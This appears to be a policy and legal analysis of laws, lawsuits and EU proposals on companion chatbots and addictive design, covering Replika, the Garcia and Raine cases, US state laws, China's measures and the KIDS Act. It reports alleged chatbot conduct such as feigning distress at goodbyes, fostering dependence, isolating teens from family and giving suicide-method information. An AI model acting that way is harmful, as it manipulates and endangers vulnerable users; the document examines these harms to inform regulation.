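The best-known European penalty against a companion app was for data protection violations, not addictive design. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way of checking ages, even though Luka said the app was not for minors.

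The authority had already ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Those worries explain its interest in Replika, but Luka could correct every violation behind the fine without making its companions any less clingy. An age check would help by keeping some children away, but it would not change how the app behaves with adults.

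### Regulators in the United States

Consumer law fits chatbots more naturally because it applies to any company that sells to the public. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that Luka, Replika's developer, had used fake testimonials and misrepresented research on the app's benefits. They also alleged that Replika encouraged emotional dependence and promoted paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments, for instance by sending blurred romantic images that users had to pay to see.

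An outside group made these allegations, and the FTC has no duty to act on them. The claims about advertising would be the easiest to prove, since the FTC could compare each advertisement with the research. The claim about dependence would have to pass the unfairness test, under which emotional harm usually does not count. The claim about the blurred images would be harder to prove than the advertising claims but easier than the dependence claim, because the images used the relationship to sell something and the FTC could count the money involved.

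On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after launch. The answers could show what each company rewards in training.

The FTC used its power to conduct studies, so the orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The FTC can use what it learns to open individual cases, but the study itself cannot require companies to change their products.

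State attorneys general have started to sue companies over their chatbots. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, alleging that Snapchat's features were addictive and that its built-in chatbot, My AI, gave minors harmful advice. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law by putting profit ahead of children's safety. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general had warned AI companies by letter that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might violate state law. Such a letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know of the risk.

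New Mexico's court order against Meta also restricts AI chatbots, but the case was mainly about social media, so it doesn't settle whether a claim against a stand-alone chatbot would succeed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia filed the first major lawsuit over a companion chatbot in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, which had ties to the company.

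She alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not verify ages, offered no adequate way to report harmful conversations or filter out sexual ones, and presented characters as real people, including a therapist and a lover. She also alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the characters' replies and its users' right to receive them. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) should count as speech.

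Conway doubted that anyone is speaking when a chatbot produces text. A newspaper editor chooses a letter for its content, but nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentence that a character sent to Setzer. The company's best reply is that its staff made many choices about how characters should talk, and that readers can value words regardless of who or what wrote them. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, so it could still make this argument later in the case.

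On the second question, Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but a manipulative reply is harder to classify. A lawsuit can challenge infinite scroll without mentioning any post, whereas a chatbot's plea for the user to stay is both a design feature and a message. A plaintiff could partly avoid this difficulty by challenging how the company trained the model instead of what the model wrote.

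Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbots than for feeds, because it covers what users post, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. The company might have some basis for using the defence when another user wrote the character, since that user's text partly shapes the replies.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settled cases. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Setzer's death. Conway decided only whether the case could proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review the ruling.

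### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. The case extends the argument from companion apps to a general-purpose assistant.

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, human-like expressions of empathy and constant agreement. They say ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also say OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. They accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety testing to launch the model before Google released a competing product.

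OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. The argument about the terms is weaker if OpenAI knew that many teenagers ignored them. To decide causation, the central difficulty, a court would have to weigh the referrals to help against everything else ChatGPT told him.

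Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California that month, some over deaths and others over delusions or psychological breakdowns in people who survived. By early 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective in any of these cases. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube gives the families some encouragement, because the companies' negligence did not have to be the sole cause of the harm.

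The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for psychological damage only if it is medically recognised, so the directive could help someone whose severe depression was caused by a chatbot, but not someone who only regretted the time they spent talking to it.

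## What do the new companion-chatbot laws forbid?

New York and California passed the first American laws written for companion chatbots. These laws deal mainly with suicide risk and with reminding people that they are talking to a machine. From 1 January 2027, Washington and Oregon will also restrict some of the ways a chatbot can keep a minor talking. China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, protect adults as well and forbid companies from making users' dependence a goal of the service.

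### New York and California

New York enacted its law in May 2025, and it took effect that November. A company that offers an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. It must also remind users at least every three hours during a conversation that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks these rules.

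California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the nation's first statute on companion chatbots, although New York's is older. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists SB 243's main duties. Companies must publish and follow a suicide-prevention protocol, and must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind that user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

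None of these duties limits what a chatbot may say to prolong a conversation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists this among the differences between California's law and the two newer ones. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

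The reminders probably do little about dependence. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never see one, and Gluck points out that SB 243 does not define how long a pause must last to end a "continuing" interaction. Most Replika users already know that it isn't a person, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, knowing this did not stop attachment from growing.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful conduct, including validating a child's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety, and optimizing engagement in a way that overrode its safety guardrails. According to DLA Piper (2025), Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it might in effect ban children from using conversational bots. His worry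 was reasonable, because almost any language model will occasionally flatter a child, and few companies could promise that theirs never would.

Newsom promised to build on SB 243 in 2026, and he signed another package of child-safety bills that September. The package includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It also penalizes technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Unlike a reminder, a session limit caps use regardless of how the chatbot talks. If teenagers can't dismiss the limit or start a new session, it could leave them more time with other people, which the French and Stanford trials suggest chatbots can displace.

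### Washington's list of techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that became law, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. If a company knows that a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot to minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques". The law defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user, and gives eight examples:

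- prompting the user to come back for companionship or emotional support
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner or building a romantic bond
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to stop chatting, cut down or delete the account
- output designed to isolate the user from family or friends, or to make the user rely on the chatbot alone for emotional support
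- encouraging a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending as a way to keep the relationship going.

The list is not exhaustive, so a court could find other techniques manipulative too. Three of the examples (praise, isolation and discouraging breaks) apply only to output "designed" to have the stated effect. A company could argue that its model picked up a habit of flattery in training and that nobody designed it. The other five do not mention design, so a message urging a lonely 14-year-old to come back for comfort would count regardless of why the chatbot sent it.

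The list most clearly covers the crudest replies to a goodbye, such as a character feigning distress by pleading that it needs the user. It is less clear whether it covers a hint at something the user will miss, which expresses no distress but kept people in the conversation longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A court could still treat the hint as a statement designed to discourage a break, but someone would have to prove that it was designed for that purpose.

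As first introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026) named only three techniques: prompting users to return, excessive praise and feigned distress at a goodbye. Legislators added the other five but replaced the outright ban with a requirement to take reasonable measures against the techniques. The final standard suits language models because a company cannot guarantee every reply but can test how its model usually responds when a teenager says goodnight.

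The first version also exempted general-purpose models unless a company offered them as companions or they behaved like companions. The enacted law dropped this exemption. It excludes business and customer-service bots that do not form emotional relationships, video-game characters that talk only about the game, simple voice assistants, and narrow educational tools. ChatGPT does not fit easily into any of these categories, because it remembers earlier conversations and people talk to it about anything. Gluck thinks the definition may cover multipurpose assistants, which would matter to families like the Raines.

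Adults get much less protection. Companies must tell them the chatbot is artificial and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but companies may use any of the eight techniques on adults unless the chatbot is directed to minors.

A violation of Washington's companion-chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* highlights the private right of action, but private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property. A family could try to recover what a teenager spent on a character, but could not sue over the teenager's distress alone. Although legislators named emotional dependency as one of their reasons for passing the law, probably only the attorney general can pursue cases in which nobody lost money.

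### Oregon's ban on engagement rewards

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers fewer products. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. Replika fits this definition well. OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship.

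Oregon's restrictions on engagement techniques apply when a company knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is a minor. The company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from responding to a goodbye by feigning distress or trying to make the user feel guilty or sympathetic. It must also prevent the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in the user or emotional dependence on them, and from misrepresenting its identity or capabilities.

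Oregon also restricts systems of "rewards or affirmations" whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximize the time a user spends with the companion. This clause comes closest of any in the four state laws to regulating a system's objective. The rewards are things the user receives, not the scores developers use in reinforcement learning. Replika's reward for logging in every day for a week is an easy example, and Washington's list does not include it. "Affirmations" might include constant praise from the model, but a plaintiff would have to show that the company used praise to increase use. The best evidence would be the company's own test results and internal messages.

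Someone who wins a case under Oregon's law receives $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs who have not lost money can still sue if they suffered another "injury in fact". According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, only private individuals, not the attorney general, can enforce the law.

The law does not specify whether each message is a separate violation. Fifty guilt-inducing replies to one teenager would cost a company $50,000 if each counts separately, or $1,000 if a court treats them as a single violation. In *Oregon SB 1546* (2026), Baker Botts expects private suits to move companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay". That will depend on whether parents find the messages and lawyers think the cases are worth bringing.

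Oregon's and Washington's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026), so no court has yet applied either.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese government departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the concern behind them to the Character.AI case, which Chinese policy discussions often cite, and to a national AI safety framework from September 2025 that listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction.

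City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, contains three provisions that bear directly on engagement:

- Article 8 bans excessively catering to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction or dependence a goal of the service.
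- Article 19 requires a company to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

Article 10 of the Chinese Measures applies to a company's objective, while Washington's law applies to techniques visible in a chatbot's behavior. A Chinese regulator could therefore, in principle, object to a company's plan even if every individual reply looked harmless. But few companies would write down "dependence" as a goal. They would write "raise 30-day retention", and the Measures do not define when pursuing retention becomes inducing dependence.

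China's Article 8 mainly regulates an effect, so a breach may be harder to prove than under Washington's clause on praise. Washington's clause requires that the praise be excessive and designed to create attachment or prolong use, while the Chinese regulator must also connect the flattery to damaged relationships. Even the Stanford trial could show a change in social contact only on average, not for any particular user.

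Article 19 covers more chatbot responses to a goodbye than either American list because it applies regardless of the emotion the chatbot expresses. Both pleading and hinting at a secret could break the rule. However, the article refers to requests made through a button, a voice command or a keyword, and it is unclear whether typing "I'm off to bed" would count.

The Measures bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners, and they require a parent's consent before children under 14 can use other human-like services. Washington restricts romantic role-play with minors but would allow a virtual grandmother that did not use manipulative techniques.

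Article 16 also requires companies to get a user's separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from chats, unless another law provides otherwise. This could keep some of the most intimate conversations out of the data used to tune a companion, although users may agree to share them.

The table compares the five laws. The full text of China's rules applies the two-hour reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents it as a measure for users who show signs of dependence.

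| Law | Whom its engagement rules protect | Reminders in long chats | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No such rules | Every 3 hours: this is not a human | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | No such rules | Every 3 hours for known minors: take a break, this is not a human | Private individuals |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Known minors and users of chatbots directed to minors | Every hour for those users, every 3 hours for others: this is not a human | Attorney general and private individuals |
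| Oregon, SB 1546 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Every 3 hours for those users: take a break, this is not a human | Private individuals |
| China | All users | Every 2 hours: watch your usage time | Government departments |

China's fines are small. The maximum of 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, applies only when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. Thirty successful $1,000 claims in Oregon would cost a company as much. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or shut a service down, which is a stronger threat than the fines. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, which none of the four American laws in the table requires companies to report.

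*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University study, compares the draft Measures with the New York and California laws. It argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship they want, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators try to shape the relationship itself. Washington and Oregon have since narrowed this difference, though only for minors.

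The Chinese academics 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the final text in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They find its key concepts poorly defined and want it to distinguish companies that serve users directly from those that do so indirectly. They also want regulators to consider people's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. The Measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a depressed 35-year-old gets only the general safeguards.

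### Objections to the American laws

Under SB 243, companies avoid the extra duties towards minors if they don't know users' ages, a weakness shared by California's feed law before 2027. Washington's law has the same weakness for chatbots not "directed to minors", and Gluck notes that the state neither defined that phrase nor authorized an agency to define it. Oregon's "reason to believe" test is better because a company could not easily ignore a user who keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework. But companies may respond to it by demanding identification from everyone, which would attach real names to very private conversations.

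Legislators could avoid part of this problem by protecting everyone from chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving. Adults would lose little under such a rule. Extending restrictions on romantic role-play to everyone would not work, because many adults deliberately choose it.

Vague wording is another common complaint. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) warns businesses about Oregon's "ambiguous and undefined terms", though it notes that nobody publicly testified against the bill. Washington's law also leaves "excessive praise" undefined. A phrase such as "I'm here whenever you need me" could be an invitation to return for emotional support or an ordinary way to end a conversation.

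The reasonable-measures requirement partly addresses this complaint, since a company that tests its model and fixes the problems it finds should not be liable for one ambiguous sentence. The larger risk is that cautious companies will make their chatbots cold towards every unhappy teenager. Warmth helped people in the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, so legislators should want companies to keep the warmth and remove only the pressure on users to stay in the conversation.

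Companies may also challenge the laws under the First Amendment. Washington's list defines forbidden replies by their content, so courts may apply strict scrutiny if they treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case left open whether that output is protected. Washington could probably defend its limits on asking children for money more easily than its limits on romantic fiction.

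The last common objection is that companies must follow different laws in different states. Baker Botts counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026, and *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes such bills as attempts to "regulate loneliness". The four state laws differ but do not obviously conflict, so a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Gluck suggests that some companies may therefore show Washington's hourly notice to all users. Complying this way becomes harder with each new law, especially for small companies.

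### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national one. When California enacted SB 243, the United States had no national rules on AI risks and the White House was trying to stop states from making their own, according to The Star's *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* (2025). Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check every user's age. A ban would largely remove the need to list forbidden techniques for minors, but it would also deprive teenagers of any benefit from companions and leave adults exposed to the same techniques.

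On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

The order exempted child-safety laws from the proposed federal override, but not from the task force's lawsuits. Washington's and Oregon's restrictions on engagement techniques would probably qualify for that exemption because they are meant to protect minors. A state that extended the same protection to adults, as China has done, would run a greater risk of having its law overridden.

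## What would the EU's KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act change?

Both laws were still proposals in early December 2026. The European Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The KIDS Act would restrict addictive design for minors and contains the EU's first rules specifically for AI companions. The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and protect consumers of all ages, but it would address addictive design mainly by giving them a right to switch it off.

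The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on each text before it becomes law. On 2 October, the Commission announced a public feedback period on the KIDS Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Kids Act draft sparks widespread feedback push to reshape digital childhoods* (2026). Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared, a day after the proposal. That law would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the blog post describes as a short time to redesign so many websites and apps. If it moves at the same pace as the Digital Services Act, which took about 22 months from proposal to adoption, it would start to apply around autumn 2029.

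### Social media under the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act is best known for its age limit, which would bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, notes that the limit is a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles. Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a limit of one hour a day that they could shorten but not extend. The age limit would apply to services with at least one risky feature, such as recommendations based on profiling or a design that encourages heavy use, and Dreyer thinks every large platform has such a feature.

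Article 9 deals with addictive design directly. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that it would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs meant to make minors use them compulsively or to excess, or likely to have that effect. The article names several such designs:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
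- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits, as streaks do.

Much of this is already in the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, but those are not binding. Article 9 combines a rule about a design's effect with a list of features. Because the effect only has to be "likely", an authority would not have to prove that the company meant to keep children scrolling or that any child was harmed. Platforms would probably argue most about what counts as a meaningful break. A break that a teenager can dismiss in a second would be as weak as the TikTok screen-time tools the Commission has criticised.

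The design rules would also affect adults. Galissaire notes that they apply by default until an age check has shown that the user is over 18, so an adult who refuses the check would get the version meant for minors. Some adults might prefer that version, but anyone who wanted the ordinary one would have to give up some privacy.

### Chatbots and emotional dependency

Article 9 covers social media and video platforms, so it would apply to a streak on Snapchat but probably not to Replika's reward for logging in every day for a week. Article 14 sets separate rules for AI companions and "general conversational chatbots". The age limit of 15 does not apply to them.

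Many young children already use these products. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children and teenagers in June 2026. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 percent. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it. An age limit that covers only social media could push more of them towards chatbots, though nobody has tested this.

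Article 14 requires companies whose chatbots are accessible to minors to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) notes that the same duties apply to companions and general chatbots. OpenAI might avoid Oregon's law by arguing that ChatGPT is not a companion, but that argument would not exempt it from Article 14.

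Showing that nobody had planned a chatbot's clingy behaviour would also not be a defence under Article 14, because the rule is based on the behaviour's likely effects. Parts of Washington's list leave that defence open.

It is much less clear when that behaviour goes too far. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages the child to come back and talk. An inspector who read the messages one at a time might find nothing wrong, but over several months the child could come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

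Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The proposal is milder than her statement, and Roeingh reads it as allowing companionship but restricting designs that turn it into dependency. A chatbot could still comfort a teenager after a bad day, but one that acted upset when the teenager left would be much harder to defend.

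Companies would have to assess these risks before releasing a chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards. An assessment before release can catch guilt-inducing goodbyes, because a tester can say goodbye repeatedly and read the replies. It is poorly suited to detecting dependency that builds up over months. In a four-week trial of about 2,000 adults, Kirk and colleagues detected a small effect of warmth on attachment. Few companies would want to run a similar trial on children, and many parents would object.

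Monitoring after release is therefore the more useful duty, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from it. A company with fewer than 50 employees, the usual EU limit for a small enterprise, can run a companion app that reaches a very large number of teenagers, because the model generates the replies. An exemption based on the number of users would fit the risk better.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports bringing companion and general chatbots under one set of rules. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, also wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified. Independent verification matters because a company that assesses its own chatbot has an incentive to describe users' dependency as satisfaction.

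Article 14 would also regulate how chatbots reach children through other services. Social networks, video platforms and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they would have to make opting out easy. Dreyer notes, however, that messaging apps do not count as social networks under the proposal, so a chatbot placed at the top of a teenager's message list might escape the rules on embedding, although its replies would still have to comply with the rest of Article 14.

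### The limit on memory

By default, chatbots could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The limit would also cover analysis derived from those conversations, such as a note that the user is shy. Roeingh points to the reasons given in recital 32, which are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

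Memory had little effect on attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although it can make a companion seem to know the user, for example by letting it ask how yesterday's argument with a friend turned out. The participants were adults who talked to the chatbot for a few minutes each weekday, so children who use a companion for hours might react differently. Still, this is the best available experiment, and it gives little reason to expect that the limit on memory alone would prevent much dependency.

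The limit would also inconvenience teenagers who don't use chatbots for companionship. A 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT to revise chemistry would have to explain again each evening which topics were difficult. Roeingh describes the limit as a default, which suggests that someone could switch memory back on. If a teenager can do so with one tap, many will, and the rule will mainly protect those who never look at the settings.

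Safety is a harder problem because a chatbot may need earlier conversations to recognize a risk. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a standard packet. Without access to Monday's conversation, the chatbot may just answer the question instead of responding with concern. Article 14 therefore allows a system to reuse earlier conversations where this is necessary for safety.

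This exception is needed, but it weakens one of the two reasons for the rule. A company cannot know which remarks will matter later, so it has an incentive to keep and analyse everything. Sensitive information would still accumulate, and only its use would change. One compromise would be to store a short warning, such as "mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday", and show the model only that in later chats. The chatbot could then respond to the danger without bringing up the girl's favourite song to seem like an old friend. However, this would depend on the software correctly deciding when to write a warning.

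A second difficulty is deciding when a conversation ends. Some companion apps show the relationship as a single continuous chat. If a company could treat six months of messages as one conversation, the limit would have no effect. California's SB 243 leaves a similar question open for its reminders. The KIDS Act could solve this fairly easily by saying that a conversation ends after a fixed period without a message, such as a few hours.

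### Who would supervise chatbots

The KIDS Act would not create a new regulator. Galissaire explains that authorities would supervise social media, video platforms, gaming platforms and app stores through the Digital Services Act's system. AI companions and general chatbots would come under the AI Act's system, in which national authorities would enforce the rules, together with the Commission and its AI Office where relevant.

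This puts chatbots under the less experienced supervisors. The Commission has spent more than two years building cases about addictive design under the Digital Services Act, while many countries were slow to name their authorities under the AI Act. Those authorities will also have to supervise products such as recruitment software and medical devices, which requires very different expertise from judging whether a 14-year-old has become too attached to a chatbot character.

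Several regulators could also share responsibility for a single company. The Commission already supervises ChatGPT's search under the Digital Services Act, an AI Act authority would check its conversations with minors, and a consumer authority could examine its subscription screens. Galissaire adds that data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data, which would probably bring them into disputes about ChatGPT's memory. The proposal acknowledges the overlap and calls for coordination. Naming one lead authority for each product would be clearer, but some regulators would have to give up power.

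### The ban on deceptive interfaces

The Digital Fairness Act would fill a gap in the Digital Services Act, whose ban on dark patterns applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 of the proposed act would forbid any business with an online interface to design or run it in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. This would cover Replika, even though its conversations are private.

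The proposal adds a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Authorities would not have to prove that a blacklisted design affected the average consumer. The Commission could add new designs later through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a full new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the Commission may extend outright bans this way, because EU treaties reserve a law's essential elements for Parliament and the Council.

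Two definitions could matter as much as the blacklist. The first settles whether scrolling is a transactional decision, which lawyers have disputed under the current directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. An authority could then challenge a design that takes only people's time, without having to connect it to a purchase.

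This might bring a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye within consumer law, including for adults. The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is evidence that such a reply can change a user's decision about whether to keep using a service. A company could still argue that the reply is not part of the "interface". The authority would then have to rely on the general rules against misleading and aggressive practices, which carry over from the old directive and do not depend on an interface.

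The second definition concerns vulnerable consumers. The current directive mentions mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal also covers any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough", since loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A man whose wife died last month would probably meet the new test, but someone who has been mildly lonely for ten years might not, even though a companion app could exploit both.

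Some rules written mainly for games would also affect companion apps. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited used in-app currencies. The proposal would require prices in such currencies to be shown in real money as well. In products directed at minors or known to be used by them, the currencies would be turned off for minors until a parent approved their use.

### The right to switch features off

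According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 covers features that can lead people to use a service compulsively or too much, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions". Businesses would mostly have to offer a way to turn them off. The published proposal therefore reaches some chatbots, although Domínguez de Olazábal's summary does not specify which AI interactions count. Simulated affection that prolongs a chat would be an obvious candidate. In April, Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, had argued that existing EU law did not adequately address AI companions and proposed ways to use the Digital Fairness Act to do so.

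The table shows how the two proposals would fit together. The middle column also applies to adults who have not passed an age check.

| Design | Minors | Adults who have shown their age |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feed on social media | Barred if it lacks meaningful breaks | Allowed, with an off switch |
| Streaks on social media | Barred if they pressure users to return | Allowed, with an off switch |
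| Simulated relationship with a chatbot | Barred if likely to create emotional dependencies | Off switch, if Article 17 covers the interaction |
| Chatbot's memory of earlier conversations | Off by default, except for safety | The KIDS Act limit does not apply |

An off switch works well for autoplay, which is a single setting, but less well for a chatbot. Users could turn off unprompted messages or log-in rewards, since app code controls them. Turning off flattery would require the company to change how the model talks, and users could not easily tell whether the switch had worked. In a companion app whose whole purpose is a simulated relationship, turning off the relationship would amount to closing the account.

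The main criticism is that the proposal leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximizing features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She works for EDRi, which wanted fairness "by design and by default". She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to get through that people blamed the law.

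The evidence supports her doubts about off switches. Netflix let users turn off autoplay, but most participants in the experiment by Schaffner and colleagues had left it on despite disliking it. In its case against Meta, the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default.

Default-off would also inconvenience the many people who like autoplay, since they would have to turn it back on. But they could do so with one setting, as could anyone who likes streaks. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, since it counts only people who chose to respond and already favoured action. A company could avoid guessing by asking each user to choose when they first open the app, with both options equally prominent.

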